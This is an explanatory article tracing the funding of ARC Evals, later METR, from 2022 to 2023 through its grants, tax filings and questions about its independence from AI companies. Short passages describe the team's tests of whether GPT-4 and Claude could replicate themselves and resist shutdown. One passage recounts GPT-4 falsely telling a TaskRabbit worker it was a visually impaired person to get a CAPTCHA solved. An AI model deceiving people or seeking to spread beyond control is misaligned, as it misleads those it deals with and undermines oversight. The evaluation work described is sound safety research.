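# How ARC Evals was funded before it became METR, 2022–2023

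## What was ARC Evals, and what did it need money for?

ARC Evals was a team that tested advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. It was part of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Beth Barnes, who had worked at the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI, led the team from its start in 2022. Its best-known work was testing early versions of two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, before the companies released them. In December 2023 the team became a separate nonprofit and took the name METR, for Model Evaluation and Threat Research.

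Before the split, charitable money for the team went to ARC, which also paid for a quite different research programme. This is the main reason it is hard to trace who paid for the tests.

### ARC before and after 2022

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in April 2021, after four years at OpenAI, where he had led the group working on the alignment of language models. Alignment means getting an AI system to act as people intend. ARC's early work on it was purely theoretical, so it needed money for little besides salaries. In early 2022, the research staff consisted of Christiano and Mark Xu, who hoped to add one or two more people, according to the notice *ARC is hiring alignment theory researchers*. They wanted methods that would keep working however large AI systems became. A later notice, *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*, describes the central problem as how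 to train a system so that it honestly reports what it believes.

The evaluations project began within months. In a hiring notice that ran between May and September 2022, the Alignment Research Center introduced "a new team" and sought a technical researcher, a web engineer, and contractors to interact with models. The team wanted to give AI companies measurements they could tie promises to. For example, a company might agree that once its models reached a certain level of ability, it would not train larger ones until it had met a certain standard of alignment.

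ARC Evals described itself on its 2023 home page as "largely siloed from ARC's other work", though the page does not mention separate accounts. Barnes ran ARC Evals, with advice from Christiano and from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

### The tests of GPT-4 and Claude

The team concentrated on autonomous replication, its term for a model's ability to survive on a cloud server, get money and computing power, and use them to make more copies of itself. In a conference talk, *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, Barnes (2023) explained that many of the ways a near-future model might do enormous harm include a stage where it spreads and becomes hard to shut down. If a model cannot manage that stage, testers can rule out many dangers at once. She also named dangers that the test would miss, such as a model that cannot run itself but can help someone build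 a biological weapon.

OpenAI described the GPT-4 work in the model's system card, a safety document appended to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). ARC had early access to several versions of the model and tested them on tasks such as carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person and installing another language model on a new server. ARC found them ineffective at replicating on their own. OpenAI wrote that the model was "probably not yet capable" of this.

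OpenAI also acknowledged two limits on ARC's access. ARC could not fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the task, and it never had the version that OpenAI released. That version could handle longer texts and in some cases solved problems better, and both improvements were relevant to the weaknesses that had limited the earlier versions. OpenAI wrote that ARC would have to test the released version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reach a reliable judgement. ARC tried to make up for some of this. Barnes said in *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 interview with the magazine *Asterisk*, that staff sometimes picked the best of several outputs or corrected the model's mistakes to estimate what a fine-tuned model might manage.

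ARC reached the same conclusion about the version of Claude it tested. It posted more about both evaluations on 17 March 2023, three days after GPT-4's release, in what is now METR's *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023).

In a famous episode from the GPT-4 tests, the model needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots, and told a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit that it was a person with poor eyesight. The model acted less independently than this suggests. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which goes back to ARC's full technical report, points out that the researchers had supplied the TaskRabbit account and suggested hiring a worker.

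In May 2024 METR wrote that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude. Its work with the models took place under non-disclosure agreements, so the team was neither allowed nor required to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody had formally agreed that its findings would affect a release. Funders nonetheless counted the two partnerships as an early success. In August 2023 Giving What We Can, a charity that writes the reports of the Longtermism Fund, a donor fund, gave them as its example of what the team had achieved. At this stage, then, donors were mostly paying for a method and for working relationships with the companies, and not yet for a check that could stop a release.

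### What the work cost

In her talk, Barnes called the team's tests "both subjective and pretty expensive". In these tests, many researchers may spend months probing one model, whereas the automatic benchmarks that other groups were building return a score quickly and cheaply.

Much of the expense was staff time. If a model's next step would be a crime or mean waiting a week for a reply, a person had to make up a plausible result. For some tasks, only a person could judge whether the model had succeeded. People also corrected the model's errors to see how far it would get if it hadn't made them. In the GPT-4 tests, someone did the web browsing, following the model's commands click by click, because the team had no good way to connect the model to the internet.

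AI companies want to hire the same people who can do this work. An Anthropic advertisement for an evaluation job, online in January 2026, lists a salary of $300,000 to $405,000, plus equity. That is too late to measure the market of 2022 and 2023, but it gives an idea of the offers a nonprofit has to compete with, without equity of its own to give. Ten people at the bottom of that range would cost $3 million a year in salaries alone.

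The team's size is less clear. Its home page mentions "a small team of employees and contractors", but neither that page nor the *Asterisk* interview gives a number. The team was growing, and in December 2023 METR was recruiting for four positions, including an engineering lead, a senior software engineer and someone to manage human feedback on the behaviour of AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves). The engineers would work on a system that could run about a hundred agents at once, each in its own isolated software environment.

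Running a system like that also takes computing power, as does fine-tuning. The AI companies provided some of it through free credits, which made ARC Evals partly dependent on them.

Giving What We Can wrote in August 2023 that the team would need further funding "on the order of millions of dollars" for its plans over the next 18 months. Longview Philanthropy, which chooses the Longtermism Fund's grants, expected the fund's contribution to go mainly to staff, and possibly to computing, depending on what else the team raised. By comparison, METR's *Updates* page records commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

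Barnes argued that if a company spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training a model that might destroy the world, it should spend at least a few percent of that on finding out whether it will. Three percent of $200 million is $6 million, roughly what her team was looking for. This argument is about how much a company should spend, and it doesn't settle whether the company itself should pay the tester.

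### Why it matters who pays

A tester who depends on the tested company for income has a reason to please it, because a harsh verdict might lose them the next contract. The danger grows when the verdict depends on judgement, and these tests required a good deal of it. Someone had to decide how much help the model could have, which of its mistakes were superficial, and whether a half-finished task was close to a success. A tester could slightly favour the company in each of these decisions without writing anything false.

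Barnes raised a version of this problem herself, saying that if such tests became part of a system of safety standards, the result must not depend on whether the auditor liked the company. She proposed recording the human tester's actions in as much detail as possible, but expected that some discretion would always remain, so some trust would still be needed.

The team's ambitions made this more pressing. ARC Evals was considering whether to propose voluntary safety standards and certify the companies that met them. It also held that the decision to build or release a model that carries a significant risk of global catastrophe cannot be left to its developer alone. Outsiders would have little reason to trust a certificate from an organization that depended on fees from the company it certified. Charitable grants remove that conflict of interest, although companies still decide who can access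 their unreleased models.

### From project to separate organisation

The dates determine which organisation a grant could have gone to and what work it could have supported.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | Paul Christiano founds ARC |
| Early 2022 | ARC has two research staff, both working on theory |
| Mid-2022 | ARC advertises jobs on its new evaluations team |
| August 2022 | GPT-4 finishes its main training, and OpenAI starts recruiting outside experts to test it |
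| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 and describes ARC's tests in the system card |
| 17 March 2023 | ARC publishes its own update on the GPT-4 and Claude evaluations |
| 19 September 2023 | ARC Evals announces that it plans to leave ARC "in the coming months" |
| 4 December 2023 | ARC Evals takes the name METR and announces that it is becoming a standalone nonprofit |

In its 4 December notice of the name change, the team wrote that it was still "wrapping up" its time at ARC, so a grant from around that date could have gone to either organisation. METR counts 2023 as its first full year of operation, which can be misleading because it was a project inside ARC for eleven months of that year.

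### How to read a grant announcement

A recipient can spend a general support grant on any of its work. ARC did only theory in early 2022, so any general support grant made then went to a theory organisation, though ARC could have kept some of the money for later. From the middle of that year, such a grant could pay for Barnes's staff, Christiano's theorists or the rent, and the grant record alone doesn't show which. Charities value general support because it covers costs that other donors avoid. Giving What We Can's report gives the example of the Center for Communicable Disease Dynamics, a research group that struggles to pay for an administrator because its funders generally restrict their grants to direct research.

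An earmarked grant is for a named team or project, so it is much better evidence of who paid for the evaluations. It is still imperfect. If a donor gives ARC $100,000 for evaluations, ARC may be able to move $100,000 of its general funds to theory, leaving the evaluations team with no more money than before. How far this happens depends on what the recipient would have done without the grant. The Longtermism Fund made that argument about its grant to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a charity whose financial reserves had attracted comment. The fund restricted its money to one project that was unlikely to go ahead otherwise, and so considered the reserves irrelevant.

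The sum in an announcement is often only a recommendation, and the funder may pay a different amount. After Longview recommends a grant from the Longtermism Fund, there are checks on the recipient and then a grant agreement before any money moves. When Giving What We Can announced the fund's August 2023 grants, including one to ARC Evals, the parties were still signing the final agreements. It also admitted that its previous report should not have promised payment in January, because the fund did not fully control the date. An announcement is therefore better evidence of what a funder intended than of how much money ARC had in a given month. Even a grant that has been paid may be returned, and ARC said it would give back one of its 2022 grants after the donor's business collapsed.

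## Who paid for ARC in 2022, when the evaluations began?

Most of ARC's 2022 funding from named donors came from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy; Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype; and the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt that November. The Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly supports individuals and small projects, gave a small amount. No published description of these grants mentions the evaluations team.

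| Date | Donor | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $265,000 | General support |
| 2022, before November | FTX Foundation | $1,250,000 | ARC gives none; it returned the money in 2024 |
| July 2022 | Long-Term Future Fund | $72,000 | Retreat for the winners of a theory contest |
| Second half of 2022 | Jaan Tallinn | $2,179,000 | General support |
| November 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $1,250,000 over two years | General support |

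### Open Philanthropy's two grants

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, mainly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. When it recommended $265,000 for ARC in March 2022, ARC did only theory. By the $1,250,000 grant in November, the evaluations team had been hiring for months, but Open Philanthropy still described ARC's work only as research on aligning AI with human interests, using wording similar to the March grant's.

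Open Philanthropy must still have known about the team, because its co-founder Holden Karnofsky was advising Barnes. Intellispect, a website that publishes extracts from charities' tax filings, also lists him as ARC's secretary and treasurer for 2022. The short description is therefore weak evidence of what Open Philanthropy expected ARC to do with the money.

The grant record of Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center*, also dates the larger award to November 2022, but the payment may have come later. Granted's *Alignment Research Center*, a profile compiled from foundations' tax filings, lists the $265,000 under 2022 but about $1.3 million under 2023. If ARC received the November grant only in 2023, it came too late for the first months of work on GPT-4.

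### Jaan Tallinn's grant and the S-Process

Tallinn's grant was by far the largest. He made it through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which recommends grants for outside donors to pay. SFF's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) lists 28 entries worth roughly $9.5 million. ARC's entry, at $2,179,000, is 23 percent of that total, and the next largest is $1 million. SFF warned in the announcement that some of the grants might fall through if they proved too difficult or slow to arrange.

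SFF sets its figures through the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". Six advisers, whom SFF calls recommenders, took part in this round. Nick Hay, Alyssa Vance and Scott Garrabrant agreed to be named publicly. Barnes had been an adviser in an earlier round, whose rules barred advisers from funding any charity in which they had a conflict of interest.

Each adviser starts by reading applications and giving each charity a marginal value function, a curve for how much good the next dollar would do given how much the charity already has. The adviser sets the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how the curve bends in between. In the simplest case, the curve is a straight line. If the first dollar is worth *v* and money stops being useful at *M* dollars, the next dollar given to a charity that already has *x* dollars is worth *v*(1 − *x*/*M*).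 The advisers discuss their assessments and revise their curves during the round.

The funder also draws a curve for each adviser, showing how much he values letting that adviser direct another dollar. A program then provisionally allocates the money, $1,000 at a time. Each $1,000 goes to the adviser whom the funder values most at that point, and then to the charity that this adviser values most. The program recalculates the curves and repeats until the money runs out. Because all the advisers' curves take account of what a charity has already received, an adviser may find that someone else has already funded a favourite charity. The funder can adjust the results before he decides what to pay.

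Suppose an adviser has $1.7 million to split between charities A and B. She values A's first dollar at 10 and thinks A could use up to $2 million. She values B's first dollar at 6 and thinks B could use up to $600,000. If the value of each further dollar falls in a straight line to zero at those limits, A gets all the money until it has $800,000. Its next dollar is then worth 10 × (1 − 0.8/2) = 6, the same as B's first. After that, A gets two dollars for every dollar that goes to B, because the value of B's next dollar falls twice as fast. A ends up with $1.4 million and B with $300,000.

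Under these rules, a charity can do very well if a single adviser is keen on it. SFF says it designed the process this way and that the results don't represent the group's average opinion. ARC's place at the top of the list therefore doesn't mean all six advisers thought it was the best applicant.

The rules also favour charities that can plausibly spend a lot. ARC's tiny theory staff alone would hardly have justified $2 million, and a second team that needed engineers and contractors made that amount much easier to justify. The plans for evaluations therefore probably helped ARC raise the money, though this is an inference, since the announcement gives no reasons for individual grants.

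### The Long-Term Future Fund's retreat grant

The Long-Term Future Fund got about 45 percent of its 2022 money from Open Philanthropy. Its payout report for January 2022 to April 2023, *April 2023* (2023), by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, lists one grant for ARC's work, for a retreat for the winners of ARC's contest on "eliciting latent knowledge". This was ARC's name for the honesty problem at the centre of its theory work. The retreat was unrelated to the evaluations team.

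The report gives two amounts for the retreat, $72,000 in a table and $54,543 in the longer write-up. The table lists the $72,000 under the name of Kyle Scott, who is ARC's treasurer according to Cause IQ's *Alignment Research Center*, a profile drawn from tax filings. The difference, $17,457, is exactly what Intellispect says ARC held at the end of 2022 in funds that donors had restricted to a particular use. ARC apparently received $72,000 and spent $54,543 of it on the retreat.

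Another small grant could be missing from the report, because 52 grantees asked the fund not to publish their grants, which totaled $1.41 million.

### The FTX grant

Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, funded charitable work through the FTX Foundation, which launched the Future Fund to make grants in February 2022. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and the Future Fund's staff resigned the same day, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute (2023). Fortune (2022) reported that the staff did not expect the fund to be able to honour many of its grants. Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of taking billions of dollars from FTX's customers to cover losses at his hedge fund, and a jury convicted him of fraud in 2023.

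ARC had already received its $1.25 million. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), it said it believed the money "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. It intended to return the full amount, but couldn't do so responsibly until the bankruptcy proceedings were clearer. Until then, it would set the money aside. It might reconsider if, for example, the customers unexpectedly got all their money back.

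In 2024 ARC returned the grant to the FTX bankruptcy estate, less legal and administrative expenses. It did not say how large those expenses were.

ARC considered this decision easy because it still had most of the money and had "other supporters happy to fill our funding gap". It thought the decision was harder for organisations that had spent their grants on projects they would not otherwise have started, and that were less likely to raise more. The nonprofit news organisation ProPublica (2022) faced a similar choice, and announced in December 2022 that it would return $1.6 million, the first part of a planned $5 million from a Bankman-Fried family foundation. Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, had no money to return. Its founder told Fortune that its trustees had turned down an offer from the FTX fund after making their own checks.

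ARC had presumably spent some, but not most, of its FTX grant, and part of that money may have gone to the first months of evaluations. But ARC promised to return the whole sum, so it had to replace whatever it had spent with other donors' money. In the end, the FTX grant paid for none of ARC's work apart from the expenses ARC deducted.

Open Philanthropy may have been the supporter that filled the gap. The only evidence is that its November grant was for exactly the amount ARC was giving up and came in the month FTX collapsed. However, Open Philanthropy describes the grant as a follow-up to its March support and doesn't mention FTX. The grant record also gives only the month, so the decision could have come before 11 November.

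### What ARC's tax filings add

On its 2022 Form 990, the public tax form that US charities file each year, ARC reported contributions of $4,466,000 and spending of $1,425,170, according to Intellispect. Those contributions probably did not include the FTX money, since the accounts show a liability of $1,250,000 with no matching expense.

Tallinn's grant, Open Philanthropy's March grant and the $72,000 for the retreat come to $2,516,000, which leaves $1,950,000 of ARC's total unexplained. Open Philanthropy's November grant would account for $1,250,000 of this if ARC counted it as 2022 income.

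Another possible source is a $1,500,000 grant to ARC from Effective Ventures, an umbrella charity that housed several grantmaking projects, including Longview Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund. Cause IQ's *Effective Ventures Foundation USA* lists the grant's purpose as "general nonprofit support" but doesn't identify the original donor. The grant was probably made in the year to June 2023, so ARC could have received the money in 2022 or 2023.

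If Tallinn's grant counted in full towards ARC's 2022 income, the Effective Ventures grant and Open Philanthropy's November grant can't both have done so, because the total would be $5,266,000, which is $800,000 more than ARC reported. If the Effective Ventures grant belongs in 2022 and the November grant doesn't, donors not identified in these records gave another $450,000. If the November grant belongs in 2022 and the Effective Ventures grant doesn't, they gave $700,000.

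The published summaries of ARC's filings don't divide its costs between theory and evaluations. Form 990 has separate entries for a charity's three largest programmes, with the cost of each. Intellispect's extract combines ARC's theory work, evaluations project and contest in one entry and gives no cost for any of them. Cause IQ's summary for 2023 describes theory and evaluations separately, but gives only one spending figure, $6,272,135, for the whole organisation.

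Judging by ARC's 2022 spending, pay for the evaluations team came to less than $600,000 in its first months. ARC hired six people for the team that year to do machine-learning research, software engineering and data generation. It paid $671,392 in salaries, of which $365,792 went to the theorist Mark Xu. Christiano took no pay, so about $306,000 was left for everyone else. ARC also spent $286,244 on miscellaneous outside services, which may have included contractors for the team. The rough ceiling of $600,000 assumes that the $306,000 and the $286,244 both went entirely to evaluations. The true figure was probably lower, since ARC also had three summer interns on the theory side.

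### Whose money paid for the GPT-4 tests?

No known grant from before GPT-4's release in March 2023 names the evaluations team, so ARC probably paid for its tests of the model out of its general funds.

ARC had enough money to do so. At the end of 2022 it had $3,345,693 without donor restrictions, after subtracting the $1.25 million it meant to return. In 2023, when it had many more staff, it spent about $520,000 a month. Even at that rate, the reserve would have lasted six months, well past GPT-4's release.

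ARC's restricted funds support the same conclusion. If a donor had given money specifically for evaluations in 2022, any part left unspent at the end of December should appear there. The only restricted money was $17,457, which matches the remainder of the retreat grant. A gift for evaluations that ARC received and spent within the year wouldn't appear in the closing balance, but it would have had to be small because the team cost so little.

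Nobody can trace a particular donor's money through ARC's general funds to the GPT-4 tests, but Tallinn probably contributed more to them than any other named donor, if his grant arrived in time. Tallinn's grant made up 59 percent of the general support that he and Open Philanthropy recommended for ARC in 2022. Open Philanthropy's $265,000 came five months before OpenAI started looking for testers, and ARC may well have spent it on theory by then.

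OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear to have paid ARC to test their models. ARC reported no income from services in 2022, according to Intellispect, or in 2023, according to Cause IQ.

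## Who funded the evaluations team by name in 2023?

The first known grants for the evaluations team itself came in 2023 and add up to about $3.49 million. Jaan Tallinn gave 53 percent of that, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI and other powerful technologies, gave 40 percent. Nearly all the rest came from the Longtermism Fund. The team used far more than this. In 2024 alone, ARC spent about $2.1 million on evaluations and gave METR another $4.6 million when the team left.

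### The largest grant in SFF's first 2023 round

In the first half of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) ran a grant round for two funders, Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute. SFF's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) lists 30 entries worth roughly $20.5 million. The largest, $3,247,000 for the evaluations team, is 16 percent of the total. FAR AI, another AI safety nonprofit, has the second largest at $2,028,000, and its two entries together come to slightly less than ARC's one.

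SFF gives the grant's purpose as "General Support of Evals Team", so it was earmarked for Barnes's team but not for any particular part of its work.

SFF didn't explain why the team did so well. Three of the six advisers let SFF name them: Olle Häggström, Steve Omohundro and Daniel Kokotajlo. As in 2022, one keen adviser could be enough to win a charity a large grant. SFF marks a grant with an asterisk if an adviser wants to oppose it publicly, but no adviser publicly opposed a grant in this round.

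Some applicants received an advance, which SFF calls a speculation grant, before the round finished. The announcement lists no advance for ARC, so the team probably received none of this money before GPT-4's release in March.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) dated its own notice of the grant 6 July 2023. FLI described a new team that was building tests of what models can do and would later build tests of whether they are aligned. It hoped the work would show how far away dangerous AI is. FLI had also organised the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in the development of advanced AI.

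### One grant in four records

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) grant is easy to count twice. SFF credits the whole $3,247,000 to Tallinn in its full table of past recommendations, but FLI lists a grant of $1,401,000 to the same team. Anyone who found both records could reasonably add them and conclude that the team had received $4,648,000.

Tallinn's own figures show what happened. He announced his giving for the year in *Jaan Tallinn's 2023 Philanthropy Overview* (2024), and a reader copied the ten largest gifts from his website into a comment below. The second largest is $1,846,000 in general support for the ARC Evals team. The two donors' amounts add up exactly to SFF's figure:

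$1,846,000 + $1,401,000 = $3,247,000

Tallinn and FLI therefore split one grant between them. Adding all three records together gives $6,494,000, exactly twice the true amount.

SFF's table has the same problem elsewhere in this round. It credits Tallinn with $358,000 for the research lab Ought, $380,000 for a University of Chicago laboratory and $22,000 for the Center for AI Safety. The Future of Life Institute's *2023 Annual Report* lists grants of the same amounts to the same recipients.

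Two more grants match FLI's figures after subtracting the advances. FAR AI's larger grant was $2,028,000, including an advance of $170,000, and FLI reports giving FAR AI the remaining $1,858,000. A grant for a research collaboration at the University of California, Berkeley was $631,000, including an advance of $150,000, and FLI reports the remaining $481,000. For the second round of 2023, SFF lists a separate amount for each of the two funders, so the error seems to be confined to the first round.

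A fourth record could inflate the total further. Cause IQ lists a $1,846,000 grant to ARC from Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away, for "General Support of Arc Evals Team". The amount and purpose match Tallinn's gift, so Founders Pledge was probably passing on his money. It also passed on money for another charity in SFF's second 2023 round. If the grant was Tallinn's money, the record is good evidence that ARC received his share, because Cause IQ draws on tax filings rather than announcements.

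The evidence that FLI paid is a little weaker. FLI's *2023 Grants* page lists its grants as "Funds allocated". Cause IQ counts seven grants to ARC but names only three of the donors, apparently those that gave most. FLI isn't among them, though its $1,401,000 should have put it third. Cause IQ's data may be incomplete, or FLI may have paid through another organisation.

### The Longtermism Fund and a public appeal

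The Longtermism Fund, which pools donations from the public, announced its $220,000 grant to the evaluations team in August 2023. By then, 598 donors had given the fund just over $750,000, so the grant was more than a quarter of that total. The other four grants in the round ranged from $52,000 to $110,000.

Longview said it chose ARC Evals for the team's "strong plan for contributing to AI governance" and its "promising early progress". Giving What We Can described the plan as having two steps. Before a company releases a large new model, someone checks whether the model is capable of anything catastrophic. If it is, the company must give strong guarantees that the model won't do it. ARC Evals worked mainly on the first step.

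Giving What We Can didn't mention the SFF grant when it estimated that the team needed millions more over 18 months, so it may or may not have accounted for the grant. But the team's later costs suggest that it would have needed millions more either way. ARC spent $2,085,647 on evaluations from January 2024 until the team left in May, excluding transfers to METR, according to Siviq, a website that republishes charities' tax filings. That is $420,000 to $520,000 a month, depending on whether the period was closer to five months or four. Eighteen months at that rate would cost $7.5 million to $9.4 million, and the SFF grant would have covered less than half of that.

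The team also raised $20,544 from 20 supporters through a public appeal on the donation website Every.org, *Donate to METR (formerly ARC Evaluations)*, which has ended. The page is undated and uses METR's name but ARC's tax number. If the appeal had this title from the start, it probably ran between the change of name in December 2023 and the separation in May 2024, and some of the money belongs to 2024. The organisers could also have renamed an older page. The date hardly affects the totals because the sum is so small.

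### Each donor's share

| Donor | Amount | Share | Best evidence of payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $1,846,000 | 52.9% | A matching grant from Founders Pledge in tax records |
| Future of Life Institute | $1,401,000 | 40.2% | FLI lists the funds as allocated |
| Longtermism Fund | $220,000 | 6.3% | The parties were signing the agreement in August 2023 |
| Every.org appeal | $20,544 | 0.6% | The website's total; date uncertain |
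| **Total** | **$3,487,544** | **100%** | |

These are shares of the money donors are known to have earmarked for the team, not of everything it received. In 2023 ARC took in $10,043,543 in contributions, more than twice its 2022 total. The earmarked grants account for only 35 percent of that. Open Philanthropy's $1.25 million and Effective Ventures' $1.5 million may also have arrived in 2023, but about $3.8 million would still have no known source. Some of it could be 2022 grants that arrived late. Some could be further gifts for evaluations, since Cause IQ doesn't name the donors of four of the grants it counts.

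Neither of Open Philanthropy's grants to ARC was earmarked for the evaluations team, and its grant list gives no reason. But by 2023 evaluations were probably the larger part of ARC's work, so much of any general grant would have gone to them.

ARC's 2024 costs allow a rough estimate of what the evaluations team spent in 2023. In 2024, ARC spent $1,880,951 on theory and about $530,000 on management. If both cost the same in 2023, evaluations accounted for about $3.9 million of the $6,272,135 that ARC spent that year. The true figure may be higher, because ARC hired three more full-time theorists in 2024 and so probably spent less on theory in 2023. On this estimate, the team's 2023 costs alone were greater than all the funding in the table.

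The earmarked grants probably paid mostly for work after the GPT-4 and Claude tests. ARC reported in its 2023 tax filing that the team had also developed a first method for testing AI agents on realistic tasks and proposed a framework for preventing harm. ARC said the framework had gained "substantial traction" among companies and policymakers.

### What ARC gave METR

After changing its name, the team remained financially part of ARC for several months. ARC reported that the separation was complete in May 2024. Barnes's pay fits this date. She earned $75,637 from ARC and $172,737 from METR that year, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, a summary of METR's first tax filing. If her salary was constant, she changed employers in the second half of April.

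ARC gave METR $4,553,935 in 2024, which it recorded as a grant for a "program spin-off". Of this, $4,477,169 was cash. The other $76,766 was almost certainly equipment. The value of the equipment on ARC's books fell from $96,644 to $134 during the year, and depreciation of $19,744 accounts for all but $76,766 of that fall.

Most of the cash can't have been left over from the 2023 grants in the table, because ARC had only $1,146,000 in restricted funds at the start of 2024. Even if all of that was for evaluations, at least $3.4 million of the transfer came from somewhere else. ARC could have drawn on its general reserves of almost $6 million or on new gifts. It raised $5.2 million in 2024, and donors may have given some of that for the new organisation.

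The restricted $1,146,000 may not have been for evaluations. Intellispect shows that ARC had a $1.25 million debt for the FTX grant at the end of 2022. A year later the debt was no longer on ARC's books, although ARC hadn't yet returned the money. ARC may have moved the money into its restricted funds. The restricted sum is $104,000 less than the FTX grant, and the difference could be the expenses that ARC deducted before paying it back. If this is right, ARC had spent all its earmarked grants by the end of 2023, which fits the estimate of $3.9 million for the team's costs. Its 2023 contributions would then probably include the FTX money, and the income without a known source would fall from $3.8 million to about $2.6 million.

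Whichever explanation is correct, donors who gave ARC general support in 2022 and 2023 probably paid for part of METR's start, though the filings don't show how much each contributed.

METR began 2024 with no net assets, since the $5,404,631 it had at the end of the year equaled its surplus for that year. It received $13,603,035 in contributions, a third of which was ARC's transfer. Impala, a database for grant seekers, lists METR's revenue and spending under 2025, but the figures match the filing for the year ending December 2024.

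Anyone who adds ARC's contributions since 2021 to METR's for 2024 will also count $4.55 million twice, because donors gave that money to ARC, which then passed it on to METR. At the end of 2024, after the split, METR still owed ARC $490,179.

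## How independent of the AI companies did this money make the team?

Because it had grants, ARC Evals did not need fees from the companies whose models it tested. It still needed those companies to give it access to their unreleased models, and some of its main donors had investments or family in the same companies. No donor or company is known to have gotten the team to change a conclusion, but companies did limit what it could test and how much of its evidence it could publish.

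### Unpaid tests and free tokens

METR writes on its website that it "has not accepted funding from AI companies", but it does use "significant free tokens" from them. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and companies charge their customers by the token. METR uses the free tokens for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, a METR page about its assessments, adds that METR accepts no compensation for them.

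These statements all date from after the split. In 2025 METR made a narrower claim, that AI companies had not paid it to run evaluations. The current wording also rules out ordinary donations from those companies.

ARC's tax filings for 2022 and 2023 make fees from AI companies unlikely, but they can't rule out gifts, because at least $2.6 million of its 2023 income has no known source. Ruling out gifts from AI companies in those years depends on METR's later statement, which presumably covers the time at ARC because METR counts 2023 as its own first full year.

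Critics disagree with METR about whether free tokens are a form of payment. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that they are, because tokens are the main thing AI companies sell and METR's are worth many millions of dollars. This argument is weak for the evaluations themselves, because a tester has to run the model, just as an accountant has to read a client's books, and free access to the books isn't considered payment. The argument is stronger for research and engineering, where METR would otherwise have to spend donors' money on tokens. ARC Evals also used free credits, so it had the same problem on a smaller scale.

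### Gifts from company employees

In 2025, METR was still open to donations from individual employees of the leading AI companies. It excluded senior decision-makers and wanted such gifts to make up less than half of its funding. This limit was loose, since with a budget of $10 million, METR could have taken $4.9 million from people whose pay and shares depended on the companies it tested.

METR now refuses all donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". It therefore tightened the rule in 2025 or 2026. The words "at the direction of" matter because wealthy people often give through a fund or foundation, which is then formally the donor.

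ARC Evals is not known to have published a rule of this kind in 2022 or 2023. The tax records don't identify all of ARC's donors, so some may have been employees of AI companies.

The ban covers employees but not investors, who can have just as much to gain from a company's success. METR promises to reduce other conflicts of interest where possible and to disclose any that remain when it reports on companies. Readers can then discount findings that a remaining conflict may have affected.

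In a February post on confidentiality, METR (2026) listed funding and relationships with AI companies among the information it sorts into six levels of secrecy. Some of that information is public, but some may not be, so outsiders may not be able to check everything.

### Donors with stakes in the companies

Jaan Tallinn, the largest named donor in both 2022 and 2023, invested in DeepMind before Google bought it in 2014 and led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic in May 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, invested in the same round. So two of ARC's main donors had money in Anthropic when the team tested its model, Claude.

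Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the team's other main donor in 2023, so the two donors weren't entirely separate. Together they gave 93 percent of the money earmarked for the team, so losing their goodwill would have been hard on the team.

There is little sign that these donors wanted the team to be lenient with any AI company. FLI campaigned for a pause in AI development. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists 2026 grants of $1,017,000 from Tallinn and $480,000 from Moskovitz to PauseAI Global, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. An investor who mainly wanted to protect his Anthropic shares would be unlikely to fund a campaign against Anthropic's business.

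A subtler bias is still possible, since someone who invests in Anthropic because it seems more careful than its rivals may also prefer to fund testers who agree. But the grants were for general support, so they gave the donors no formal say over any particular test.

### Open Philanthropy and Holden Karnofsky

Open Philanthropy also had ties to both companies through Holden Karnofsky, its co-chief executive when it made its 2022 grants to ARC. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, then purely a nonprofit, $30 million, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he stayed until 2021. The grant didn't give Open Philanthropy a share in OpenAI's profits, so by the time of the GPT-4 tests it mostly reflected a past relationship.

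Karnofsky's tie to Anthropic was closer. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is the company's president and co-founder, and her brother Dario is its chief executive. In 2022 Karnofsky was also an officer of ARC and an adviser to Barnes, so he had some influence over both the money and the work. Gyges points out that Karnofsky now works at Anthropic.

Nobody has shown that Karnofsky affected the test of Claude, and METR doesn't count the test as an audit. But an accounting firm would not normally let someone in his position advise on an audit of his wife's company.

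### The argument over METR's independence

Around the end of 2023, an online critic asked whether METR was supposed to be the independent body that would evaluate Anthropic's models. The critic cited Open Philanthropy's $1,515,000 in grants to ARC and Karnofsky's marriage, and concluded that METR wasn't independent, but admitted that no other organisation seemed better placed to do it. The grant total is right, but the grants were for ARC as a whole, and the smaller one came before the evaluations team existed.

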